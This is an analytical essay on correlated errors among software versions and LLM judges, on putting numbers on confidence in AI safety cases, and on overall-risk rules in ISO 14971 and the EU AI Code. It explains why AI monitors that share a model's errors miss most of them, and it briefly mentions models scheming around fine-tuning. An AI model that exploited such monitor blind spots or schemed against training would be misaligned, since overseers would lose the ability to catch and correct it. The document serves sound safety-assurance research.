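The first term, E[θ]², is the probability that two programs both fail on an input if their failures are independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. In any realistic task some inputs are harder than others, so programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even when none was copied from another. If one program fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the next program is more likely to fail on it too.

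The coding agents show how large the second term can be. On each of 419 inputs, 18 of the 48 programs failed, so θ was about 37.5% for those inputs. If new programs from the same agents behaved similarly, a pair of them would both fail on about 419 × 0.375² = 59 of those inputs per million tests. Squaring the average failure rate instead gives an expected 0.15 joint failures per million tests.

Adding more versions to a vote eventually helps on inputs that fewer than half the programs get wrong. A vote among all 48 programs would have been right on every one of the million inputs, because at most 18 failed at once. But the improvement can be slow. On an input with a θ of 37.5%, three new programs would produce a wrong majority 32% of the time, and nine would still do so 22% of the time. In a hypothetical case from Eckhardt and Lee, getting the failure rate below 1 in a billion takes 17 versions,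 whereas five would be enough if failures were independent. If 60% of programs fail on an input, adding versions makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

Littlewood and colleagues point out that project managers can rarely estimate θ because doing so requires many programs for the same task. Coding agents have made such programs cheap to produce. A developer could generate 50 versions and look for inputs on which they disagree, even without a reference program. In the experiment with coding agents, this would have exposed the 419 hard inputs, where 30 programs gave one answer and 18 gave another. Ron and colleagues suggest using such clusters to find ambiguities in specifications. The method would still miss mistakes that all the versions share.

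### Deliberate diversity

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs that developers write by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function. For one program by method A and one by method B,

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to struggle with the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative.

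Suppose half of all inputs are type 1 and half are type 2. 2% of the programs written by method A fail on any given type 1 input, and none fail on type 2 inputs. For method B, the pattern is reversed. Programs written by either method fail on 1% of inputs on average. Two method A programs both fail on an average of 0.02% of inputs, twice the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent. A method A program and a method B program never fail on the same input.

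Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application, so developers cannot count on this benefit. They also warn against choosing a method only because it is different. If method B is much less reliable than method A, a mixed pair can be worse than two programs by method A. In a majority vote among three programs, mixing methods can be worse than using a single method, even when the methods are equally reliable on their own.

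They still advise requiring different methods where there is some reason to expect those methods to have different weaknesses. Using different programming languages did not give the coding agents' programs different weaknesses, because the wrong formula for a circle is as easy to write in Rust as in Pascal. A developer might do better to ask one agent to derive a formula and another to search numerically for a circle that fits.

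Shared tests can also make the versions less diverse. Debugging makes each version more reliable, but if every team debugs against the same cases, the remaining faults are more likely to be ones those cases miss in all the versions. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off. Knight and Leveson drew a separate set of acceptance cases for each student's program to avoid filtering out common faults.

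### Correlated errors among language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would give 33%. Models from the same company were more alike. Two highly accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure of similarity, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

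Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means they err on exactly the same cases. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

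*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives perhaps the clearest evidence that dependence makes models more likely both to be right together and to be wrong together. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were right on 290 of 1,000 items, about ten times as many as their individual error rates would predict if their errors were independent. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 91% of the time.

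The people in that study often disagreed with each other, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. But Kohli found that variation in disagreement from item to item explained only a small part of the shortfall, and a separate test on preferences between responses gave a similar result.

To express the loss, researchers often calculate an effective number of judges,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

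where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this is about 2.2. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues caution that the number measures lost statistical information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

Votes among models have had mixed results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not show which one was right. In *SynthAVE*, by contrast, the panel outperformed each of its members.

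Some pairs of models seem to have different weaknesses. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the error patterns of a Claude model and a Gemini model, while several weaker models averaged 0.90 with one another. Hossain and colleagues found that strong models shared few errors with much weaker ones. On one dataset, adding five weaker judges to six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, although the three best models alone gave the most accurate vote. A developer therefore has to measure the dependence for the particular models and task rather than rely on which companies made the models.

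### When one model checks another

Suppose two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, about the rate of the strongest models in Hossain and colleagues' test, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56. When one is wrong, the probability that the other is also wrong is

8% + 0.56 × 92% ≈ 60%

A second judge therefore catches about 40% of the first one's errors, though its 92% accuracy alone would suggest that it catches 92%.

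When both judges choose the same one of two responses, they are wrong about 5% of the time, compared with 8% for a single judge. If their errors were independent, they would be wrong less than 1% of the time. An approver who counts the two judgements as separate evidence for a safety claim would therefore put too much trust in their agreement.

Shared errors also affect the tests that claims must pass. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. Suppose an AI judge scores the 299-trial test for a failure rate of at most 1%, and overlooks 60% of the failures. A system that fails exactly 1% of the time then has about a 30% chance of passing, instead of the test's stated 5%. If the same judge scores the tests for ten different claims, its errors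 are a common cause that can let many false claims pass together.

A checker that sees another model's answer may be easier to mislead than one that works alone. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a model gives more weight to outside errors that match its own likely mistakes. The checker would then be least able to reject the other model's errors when it was likely to make the same ones itself.

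Most of these studies use exam questions or comparisons between responses, so a developer cannot use their correlations to work out how often a monitor will miss a dangerous action. The developer needs to know the monitor's miss rate on the failures that the monitored model produces. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of model and judge against trusted answers, and a developer would need to repeat this whenever the model or the judge changed.

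Other kinds of checks can avoid the shared misconception. In the coding experiment, two programs with the same wrong formula would have given the same outputs on all 419 inputs, and only comparing them with the reference program revealed the error. Similarly, a fixed spending limit on an AI agent blocks any payment above the limit, even when the agent and a second model would both approve it.

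## A cyber-misuse safety case and the confidence each claim needs

A safety case is an argument that a whole system is safe enough, based on things such as the developer's test results, safeguards and emergency plan. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined how confident a decision-maker could be in the conclusion of such an argument. They took a template by Arthur Goemans and colleagues for the claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", expanded a small part of it, and gave each component a probability.

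The template uses an inability argument, which relies on what the model cannot do. The main claim has two parts, that the model would not give attackers extra help with conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel ones. Barrett and colleagues thought this kind of argument might be adequate for the models of early 2025. They expected more capable models to need a different argument, such as one that safeguards keep a dangerous ability under control.

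### A claim about shutting down within seven days

They organised the argument using Assurance 2.0, a method that the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby described in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Its arguments consist of claims, the evidence for them, and side-claims, which state the conditions under which a step is valid. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt any of these.

Testers cannot check a model for types of attack that nobody has thought of yet, so the developer has to notice them after release. The claim in the expanded fragment is that the developer would detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three other claims support it, each with its own evidence and side-claim. All the numbers are hypothetical.

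| Claim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The developer updates the safety case within 5 days of detection | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The developer takes the model offline within 1 day of the main safety claim becoming false | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A seventh component, with a confidence of 0.8, is the side-claim that these activities follow one another without delay.

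The side-claims show where the argument could fail. For example, a successful test of the shutdown procedure supports the third claim only if the test was realistic. One defeater is evidence that people have not followed the procedure when under pressure to keep a system online. Another, which concerns the first claim, is that novel attacks have sometimes gone undetected for many weeks.

### The product and the sum of doubts

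Suppose first that all the side-claims are certain, which leaves three confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. Doubt is 1 minus confidence, so the doubts are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2.

The product rule assumes that the claims are independent and multiplies the confidences:

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.43

The sum-of-doubts rule applies the union bound, so it holds for any kind of dependence. The probability that all three claims are true is at least

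1 − (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.30

Once the side-claims have their own values, the seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts method gives a confidence of 0. Multiplying the seven confidences gives only 0.17.

Barrett and colleagues make a mistake in deriving the second rule. They write that if the doubts are independent, the probability of at least one false claim equals the sum of the doubts. The two are equal only if the doubts are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two claims can be false together. In the example, independence gives a 57% chance of at least one false claim, not the 70% given by the sum.

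The mistake affects how they judge the two rules. They point out that the same staff and budget may support monitoring, revision and shutdown, so the three claims are probably not independent. This is a good objection to the product rule, but not to the sum of doubts.

Both rules also give the chance that the developer meets all three deadlines, which the seven-day claim doesn't require. A developer that took two days to detect an attack and three to update its safety case would miss the first deadline but could still finish within seven days. Confidence in the seven-day claim could therefore be higher than the figure from either rule.

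Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reworked the same fragment and concluded that the product is exact here. Their reason is the chain rule of probability:

P(all three) = P(detection) × P(revision, given detection) × P(removal, given both)

In their view the claims already have this conditional form, since the second is about what happens after detection and the third about what happens after revision. But the wording does not make the numbers conditional. An understaffed security team could make both the detection and revision claims false, so learning that detection works would also raise confidence in revision. The product is exact only if the assessor estimated the second number assuming the first claim was true, and the third assuming the first two were.

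### Why each component needs 99.3%

A decision-maker would want far more than 43% confidence before relying on a shutdown plan. Barrett and colleagues therefore worked backwards from 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, assuming equal confidence in all seven components. Under the sum of doubts, the seven doubts can total at most 5%, so each can be at most 0.71%. Under the product rule, each confidence must be at least the seventh root of 0.95. Both rules give a minimum of about 99.3% confidence in each component.

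The two rules agree closely because the doubts are so small. If each component had a confidence of 95% instead, the fragment would have a guaranteed confidence of 65%, or 70% under independence. A complete safety case is much longer than this fragment. If it had 70 equally certain components, each would need a confidence of about 99.93%.

Some claims can meet such a standard. For example, a claim that a model scored below a certain level on a test follows almost directly from the test record. But a claim that executives would shut down a profitable model within a day is a forecast, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could make such forecasts with 99.3% confidence.

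To see how an assessor might arrive at such numbers, the researchers replaced a panel of human experts with 50 instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each assigned a role such as economist or policy analyst. Each instance estimated a probability, received a summary of the panel's answers and could revise its estimate, for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the panel's probabilities matched the outcomes better than those of the forecasting site Metaculus. The researchers then had the panel estimate the probabilities of eight defeaters of the cyber template. Its estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of them and 19% for the eighth, that models might scheme to get around fine-tuning.

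Across ten runs of the panel, the estimates varied little, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points. But copies of one model can all make the same mistake, so this consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. The panel also tended to give less extreme probabilities than Metaculus, but a safety case needs probabilities very close to 100%. A test of 100 questions is also too small to establish that a rating of 99.3% is reliable. It would take about 420 independent claims with that rating, all of them true, to show with 95% confidence that such ratings are wrong at most 0.7% of the time.

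### From confidence to failure rate

A confidence of 99.3% in a claim does not mean that the system fails 0.7% of the time. Peter Bishop and colleagues derived a conservative bound that connects the two. Suppose an assessor has a confidence of 1 − x that a system's probability of failure per use is at most y. If the claim is true, the next use fails with a probability of at most y. If it is false, the assessor may know nothing about the true rate and has to allow for certain failure. The overall probability of failure is therefore at most

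(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

With 99.9% confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, x is 0.001 and y is 0.0001, so the bound is 0.0011, or about 1 in 900. The doubt contributes ten times as much to the bound as the claimed rate does. An assessor could support an overall figure of 1 in 10,000 with 99.995% confidence in a rate of 1 in 20,000. With only 95% confidence, the bound never falls below 1 in 20, however low the claimed rate is.

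A system that misses a target of 1 in 10,000 probably does not fail every time, so this may seem too pessimistic. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) answers a similar objection to a related method. Such a method finds the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs and test results, so an assessor who finds the result absurd should be able to point to the evidence that rules it out.

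If that evidence shows that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100 even when the original claim is false, the bound in the example improves from about 1 in 900 to about 1 in 9,100. Buhl and colleagues' calculation for catastrophic risk also included an estimate of the rate if the system missed its objective. A safety case is therefore more useful if it supports a second, weaker claim about how high the failure rate could be if the first claim is false.

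The bound applies to a single use. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, considered long periods of operation. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a program has no faults, and expects it to fail 1 time in 1,000 if it does have one. The probability that it completes n independent uses without a failure is

0.99 + 0.01 × 0.999ⁿ

The program's chance of completing n uses without a failure never falls below 99%, however large n becomes. Its chance of failing on the first use is 1 in 100,000. A different program with a known failure rate of 1 in 100,000 per use has the same chance of failing on its first use, but would almost certainly fail at least once in a million uses.

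Developers can therefore make a strong claim, such as that the system poses no cyber risk, and accept lower confidence in it. Or they can claim only that the probability of harm above a certain size is below some limit, which is easier to support. Barrett and colleagues also describe these two strategies. For a long deployment, even moderate confidence that a failure is impossible can be worth more than high confidence that it is rare. But few claims about what an AI model will never do could warrant even moderate confidence.

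### The dispute over putting numbers on confidence

Barrett and colleagues do not recommend using the final figure to decide whether a deployment is safe. They think the numbers are more useful for comparisons. For example, if the developer resolved the doubt about detecting attacks, confidence in the first claim might rise from 0.6 to 0.85, which would raise the product for the whole fragment from 0.17 to 0.25. Resolving the doubt about the shutdown might raise confidence in the third claim from 0.8 to 0.9, which would raise the product only to 0.20. The developer should therefore start with detection, unless that takes much more effort. The sum of doubts can't show this difference because it gives 0 in all three cases.

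Many safety-case practitioners distrust even this much quantification. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* According to Barrett and colleagues' summary, 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single number. One alternative is to report how many doubts the developer has resolved, such as six of eight. This avoids guessing probabilities, but nobody has defined how much each resolved doubt should increase confidence.

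Graydon and Holloway made a more detailed criticism in 2017, after reviewing 12 methods for calculating confidence. They found that the inventors usually gave examples but did not test whether the methods worked. Some methods also gave implausible results. In one example, a system was safe only if its list of hazards was complete. Reducing confidence that the list was complete from 85% to 0.01% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

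In another example, two claims have confidences of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. If the assessor splits the stronger claim into ten smaller ones, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, even though there is no new evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would not produce the first result. They multiply by the confidence in the side-claim that the list is complete, so 85% confidence reduces the total to 76.5%, and at 0.01% they would reject the argument altogether. They consider the second example contrived, because each tenth of a test campaign deserves less confidence than the whole. That is reasonable, but it relies on assessors to lower their estimates when they divide a claim.

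The product and sum-of-doubts rules have the opposite problem. A more thorough safety case usually states more claims, and every extra doubt lowers the calculated confidence. Splitting one claim into ten that are together equivalent to it doesn't change the chance that the original claim is true. The calculated confidence falls only if the ten estimates are inconsistent with the original one, or if splitting the claim revealed a doubt that the assessor had overlooked.

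These examples reflect a disagreement about how numbers affect decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby cite cases on both sides. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted "fair chance" differently, which a percentage might have prevented. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty, even though engineers were seriously concerned about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

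### Soundness first, then probability

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend assigning a probability to an argument only after it has survived checks and challenges. An assessor first checks that the conclusion follows from the claims and that the evidence is strong enough. Challengers then look for defeaters, and an unresolved defeater leaves every claim above it unsupported. They call the aim "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible new information would change the decision.

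They also want assessors to ask how much the evidence changed their confidence. If an assessor was 94% confident before a test and 95% confident after it, the test provided little evidence.

Checking for soundness first prevents a high average from hiding a very weak claim. It does not show how likely all the claims are to be true together, because Assurance 2.0 treats a claim as true once its evidence is weighty enough. A hundred claims, each with a 1% chance of being false, could all pass that check, even though on average one of them would be false.

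The method partly deals with this through its rules for residual doubts, which the developer accepts without resolving. Someone has to judge how likely each doubt is to matter and how serious the consequences would be. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise that minor doubts can add up, and suggest that ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks software might be acceptable but a hundred might not. This limits the total without using probabilities.

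Barrett and colleagues found the rule hard to apply to their fragment. If some doubt remains about whether monitoring would detect a novel attack in time, the developer has to estimate the harm from attacks nobody has imagined. They suggest the safety case could put more weight on resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it.

### Choosing a formula that fits the argument

By late 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended multiplying the confidences or adding up the doubts for general use. Both methods give very low confidence for long arguments, whatever their structure. They now choose a formula based on how the claims support the conclusion. For three claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, the results are as follows.

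| How the claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, with unknown dependence | 1 minus the sum of doubts | At least 0.55 |
| All are necessary and independent | Product | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the one before, with conditional confidences of 0.89 and 0.95 for the second and third | Chain rule | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate share of the situations: 50%, 30% and 20% | Weighted average | 0.865 |
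| Each supports the whole conclusion, with completely overlapping evidence | Highest confidence | 0.9 |
| Each supports the whole conclusion independently | 1 minus the product of doubts | 0.997 |

The same three numbers can therefore give a confidence of 55% or 99.7%, depending on the formula. The choice of formula matters more than small changes in the estimates, and a developer who wants approval has an incentive to choose one that gives a higher confidence.

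The weighted average can overstate confidence in the whole case. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from everything else, with confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% respectively. The weighted average is 90.5%, which is correct if exactly one of these situations will occur and the weights are their probabilities. But a widely used AI system is likely to encounter all of them. Concluding that the system can handle every one requires all three claims to be true, and the confidence in that is 68% if the claims are independent.

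### Several arguments for the same claim

The last row of the table describes a way to reach very high confidence without needing it in any single argument. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that should contain no unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence that it contains none, and static analysis, which examines code without running it, gives 90%. If the two are independent, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

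They then multiply this 99.5% by 90%, their confidence that the two arguments are different enough, and get 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. They conclude that a second argument adds little when its independence is in doubt. But their result is too low, because the test results still support the claim with 95% confidence even if the arguments are not independent. Allowing for this gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

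For the seven-day fragment, two independent arguments, each giving 91.5% confidence, would be enough to raise confidence in one component to 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues suggest two sources of evidence about monitoring: automated analysis of dark-web chat groups and reports that companies' security centres share with one another. A second source helps most if its results would be surprising if the claim were false.

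Suppose the first source leaves 60% confidence that monitoring works. The second gives a favourable result 90% of the time if monitoring works and 30% of the time if it doesn't. A favourable result then raises the confidence to

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 82%

If the second source only repeats what the first one reported, a favourable result from it is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so the confidence stays at 60%.

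Adding more arguments cannot remove doubt about an assumption they all share. Both sources could miss an attack that leaves no trace in chat groups or company networks. If there is a 1% chance that such attacks make the detection claim false while both sources look favourable, confidence in the claim cannot exceed 99%, so the component cannot reach 99.3%.

Dependence does not always have a large effect, though. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) considers a system that works if at least two of its three components work. If the components failed independently, the system would have a 33.8% chance of failing, while one estimate that accounts for the measured dependence gives about 37%. The paper presents this as an illustration, because pairwise measurements do not determine how often all three components fail together.

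### Doubts that are missing from the argument

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises frontier safety cases for departing from established safety engineering. One example is the cyber template's claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks. The template supports this claim with evidence but gives no argument for why the evidence is sufficient.

Barrett and colleagues' fragment expands that claim and partly answers the criticism by stating the missing steps and side-claims. This also lowers the calculated confidence. The product is 0.43 when the side-claims are treated as certain and 0.17 when doubts about them are included. The lower figure reflects the uncertainty better, because those doubts would exist even if nobody had written them down.

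Feakins and colleagues also object that frontier safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy. Aircraft engineers argue that an aircraft is safe by citing the choices they made throughout its design, as well as the absence of crashes during tests. An AI developer could similarly include its choices of training data and methods in the safety case, and keep updating the case until it retires the system. Barrett and colleagues agree that developers should build the system and its safety case together.

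Without this, Feakins and colleagues warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision someone has already made. A numerical threshold could make this worse, because if a fragment needs 95% and falls short, raising a few subjective estimates is much easier than improving the monitoring. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company look for defeaters, and those people would also need to challenge the estimates.

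Even an honest calculation covers only the hazards that someone included. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, say that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to check that a system met its safety requirements. They attribute modern aircraft accidents to mistakes in the requirements, often because someone missed or misjudged a hazard. The corresponding mistake in a safety case is a missing claim, and high confidence in the other claims does not make up for it.

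The cyber fragment has a gap of this kind. Its argument elsewhere that seven days is fast enough is that no past novel attack caused more than $1 billion in losses in the seven days after detection. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that this considers only financial harm. It also leaves out any damage before detection. A developer could be right about all three deadlines and still have no argument about an attack that disrupted hospitals for weeks before anyone noticed it.

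## Medical-device and EU rules on individual and overall risk

The cyber safety case covers one kind of harm, but a developer has to decide whether to release a model that could cause several. ISO 14971, the international standard on managing the risks of medical devices, and the EU's Code of Practice for advanced AI models both require a judgment on each risk and on all the risks together. Neither gives a formula for the overall judgment.

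### Overall residual risk in medical devices

The 2019 edition of ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A manufacturer lists the situations in which its device could hurt someone, estimates the risk of each, and reduces it where necessary, preferably through safer design and otherwise through protective features or warnings. It then compares each remaining risk, called the residual risk, with criteria it set in advance. It may accept a residual risk that fails these criteria if reducing it further is impracticable and the medical benefit outweighs the risk.

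Clause 8 of the standard also requires the manufacturer to evaluate the overall residual risk by weighing the contributions of all the residual risks against the benefits of the device's intended use. The manufacturer must choose the method and criteria beforehand, and the criteria can differ from those for individual risks. A device can therefore pass on every individual risk and still fail as a whole. In that case, the manufacturer has to add safeguards or change the device or its intended use. EU medical-device law also requires judgments of both individual and overall residual risk, and Article 9 of the EU AI Act uses nearly the same words for high-risk AI systems.

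A companion guide, ISO/TR 24971 (2020), explains how to carry out this step but recommends no single method. A manufacturer can plot all the residual risks on one chart of probability against severity, where a cluster just inside the acceptable region would be a warning sign. The manufacturer can also check whether safeguards conflict, or whether the device has so many warnings that users will ignore them, and can compare the device with similar ones already on the market, including their records of harm. The guide also suggests a review by clinicians who did not help develop the device.

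The standard does not require manufacturers to add up individual risks, partly because they often have no numbers that can be added. Many rate probability and severity in words or on a scale from 1 to 5. Such a scale puts risks in order, but a severity of 4 is not twice a severity of 2, so a total of the scores would mean little. For some risks, including many software failures, the manufacturer cannot estimate a probability and has to judge by the severity of the possible harm. How much total risk is acceptable also depends on the device's benefits. A total risk that would be intolerable in a tooth-whitening device could be acceptable in one that keeps patients with heart failure alive.

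If several situations can lead to the same harm, the guide allows the manufacturer to combine their probabilities, for instance with a fault tree like the ones aircraft engineers use.

Suppose hospitals use an AI program that looks for bleeding in brain scans. It moves suspicious scans to the front of the queue, and a radiologist later reads every scan. The manufacturer has found 12 ways the program could contribute to serious brain damage, such as missing a bleed or mistaking it for an old injury. The limit for each is 1 case in 10,000 scans, and the manufacturer estimates 1 in 20,000 for each, so all 12 pass.

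If the hospitals perform 200,000 scans a year, each of the 12 problems causes an average of 10 cases of brain damage, and together they cause 120. The manufacturer can add the cases together because the harm is the same. The combined rate is 6 in 10,000, which is six times the limit for any one problem. But if faster treatment prevents 200 such cases a year, the program still does more good than harm, and the manufacturer could reasonably accept the overall risk.

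That conclusion depends on the assumption, used in all 12 estimates, that radiologists catch 90% of the program's mistakes in time. If they come to trust the program and catch only 50%, five times as many mistakes reach patients. The expected harm rises from 120 cases a year to 600, three times as many as the program prevents. A reviewer who looked at one risk at a time could easily miss that every estimate relied on the same people staying alert.

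The overall review is also well suited to finding conflicts between safeguards. For example, making the program more sensitive would reduce missed bleeds, but the extra false alarms would push other patients down the queue.

### The EU Code's acceptance measures

The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that these providers can follow to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on systemic risk, along with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. The experts assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

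Every provider that signs the Code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It must also look for other systemic risks its model might pose.

Measure 4.1 covers how the provider decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each risk, the provider defines tiers, described mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. If tiers don't suit a risk, the provider may use another kind of criterion, except for the four risks that every provider must assess.

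METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for a hypothetical developer. A model reaches one of the framework's example cyber tiers when it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours.

The provider must then explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether "each identified systemic risk" and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable, and justify why this approach ensures that both are. When it applies its criteria, it must include a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that do not bring out the model's full abilities, and safeguards that people may get around. For instance, a provider might treat a model as having reached the eight-hour tier once it can solve four-hour challenges.

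Under Measure 4.2, the provider may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or look likely to become unacceptable soon, the provider must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

Measure 7.2 concerns the report that the provider sends to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and explain how the provider decided to go ahead. It must also describe the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification would no longer hold. This requirement is unusually useful because it makes a provider name the assumptions its approval depends on before any of them has failed. If one of the conditions occurs, the provider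 must update the report.

### What the Code leaves undefined

Measure 4.1 requires providers to apply their criteria to each identified risk and to determine whether the overall risk is acceptable too, but it does not explain how to get from the individual verdicts to the overall one. The measure is more naturally read as requiring some further step, because if the overall risk were acceptable whenever each individual risk was, there would be no reason to mention it separately. The glossary defines tiers and acceptance criteria but has no entry for overall systemic risk.

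The estimates may be impossible to combine, because the Code lets a provider express one risk as a word such as "moderate", another as a pair such as "unlikely" and "high impact", and a third as ranges of probability and financial damage.

The Code requires a safety margin suited to each risk, but it does not require an additional margin to account for the number of risks. A provider that discovers a fifth risk does not have to tighten its limits on the other four, so the total risk can grow with each risk added, as it did for the aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions.

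Providers also have no instructions for handling interactions between risks. When they identify risks, they consider whether one could trigger another or start a chain reaction, but the acceptance measures do not cover these interactions. The combined harm can be worse than the two harms would be separately. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals during an epidemic would probably kill more people than the same attack in an ordinary month.

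ISO 14971, the medical-device standard, also weighs overall risk against the device's benefits, which Measure 4.1 does not mention. A manufacturer applying the standard evaluates one device with a stated purpose, but people use a general-purpose model for almost anything.

The Code is clearer about versions of a model. Its references to a model generally include all the versions that together create the risk, such as widely used ones and ones with few safeguards. According to Commission guidelines that METR quotes, everything a provider later develops from the same large training run is part of the same model, and the provider must assess that model's risk continuously. This prevents a company from dividing a model into many small releases and judging each one alone. These rules do not combine the risks of separate models, whether they come from one company or several.

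The experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing the text regularly, for example every two years, and asked the AI Office to keep publishing guidance on how to comply. Guidance on overall risk would be easier to write after several providers had tried to justify a judgment about it, which is an advantage of leaving the method open. In the meantime, though, providers can interpret the phrase very differently.

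### How published frameworks handle overall risk

Under the Code, each provider needs a framework that describes how it assesses risks and decides whether to accept them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares such frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with Measure 4.1, which it describes as calling for "clear and measurable thresholds" for each identified risk. An outsider can check fairly easily whether a framework contains such thresholds, but it is much harder to check whether a company has a sensible method for judging overall risk, because nobody has agreed what one would look like.

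In its example framework, METR tells developers that the Code requires them to have some process for judging overall risk but does not prescribe one. In the August 2025 version, METR offered three examples: a limit on a particular outcome ("No more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure), a list of severe outcomes to avoid, and a suggestion from NIST to measure risk by multiplying impact by likelihood.

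The 10% limit combines some risks, since damage to infrastructure could result from criminals using the model or from the model acting on its own, but it covers only one outcome. NIST's formula measures a single risk in the unit of its impact, so it provides no way to add deaths to manipulated votes.

The November version kept only NIST's suggestion and added a review procedure. Reviewers inside and outside the company examine the proposed decision and the evidence, then report to the people who oversee risk, who can ask for more tests or safeguards before they decide. Reviewers who see all the evidence could notice that several verdicts rely on the same safeguard, though this largely depends on whether anyone asks them to look for it. METR does not present the draft as a model of good practice and says it does not believe the framework would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

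OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, summarizes the framework the company maintains under the Code and also serves to comply with a California law. It covers the same four risks. To decide whether to accept the remaining risk, OpenAI reviews the tiers for each category and applies safety margins. For example, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. OpenAI describes its decision about whether a model has reached a threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", but its section on accepting risk includes no separate test for the four categories together.

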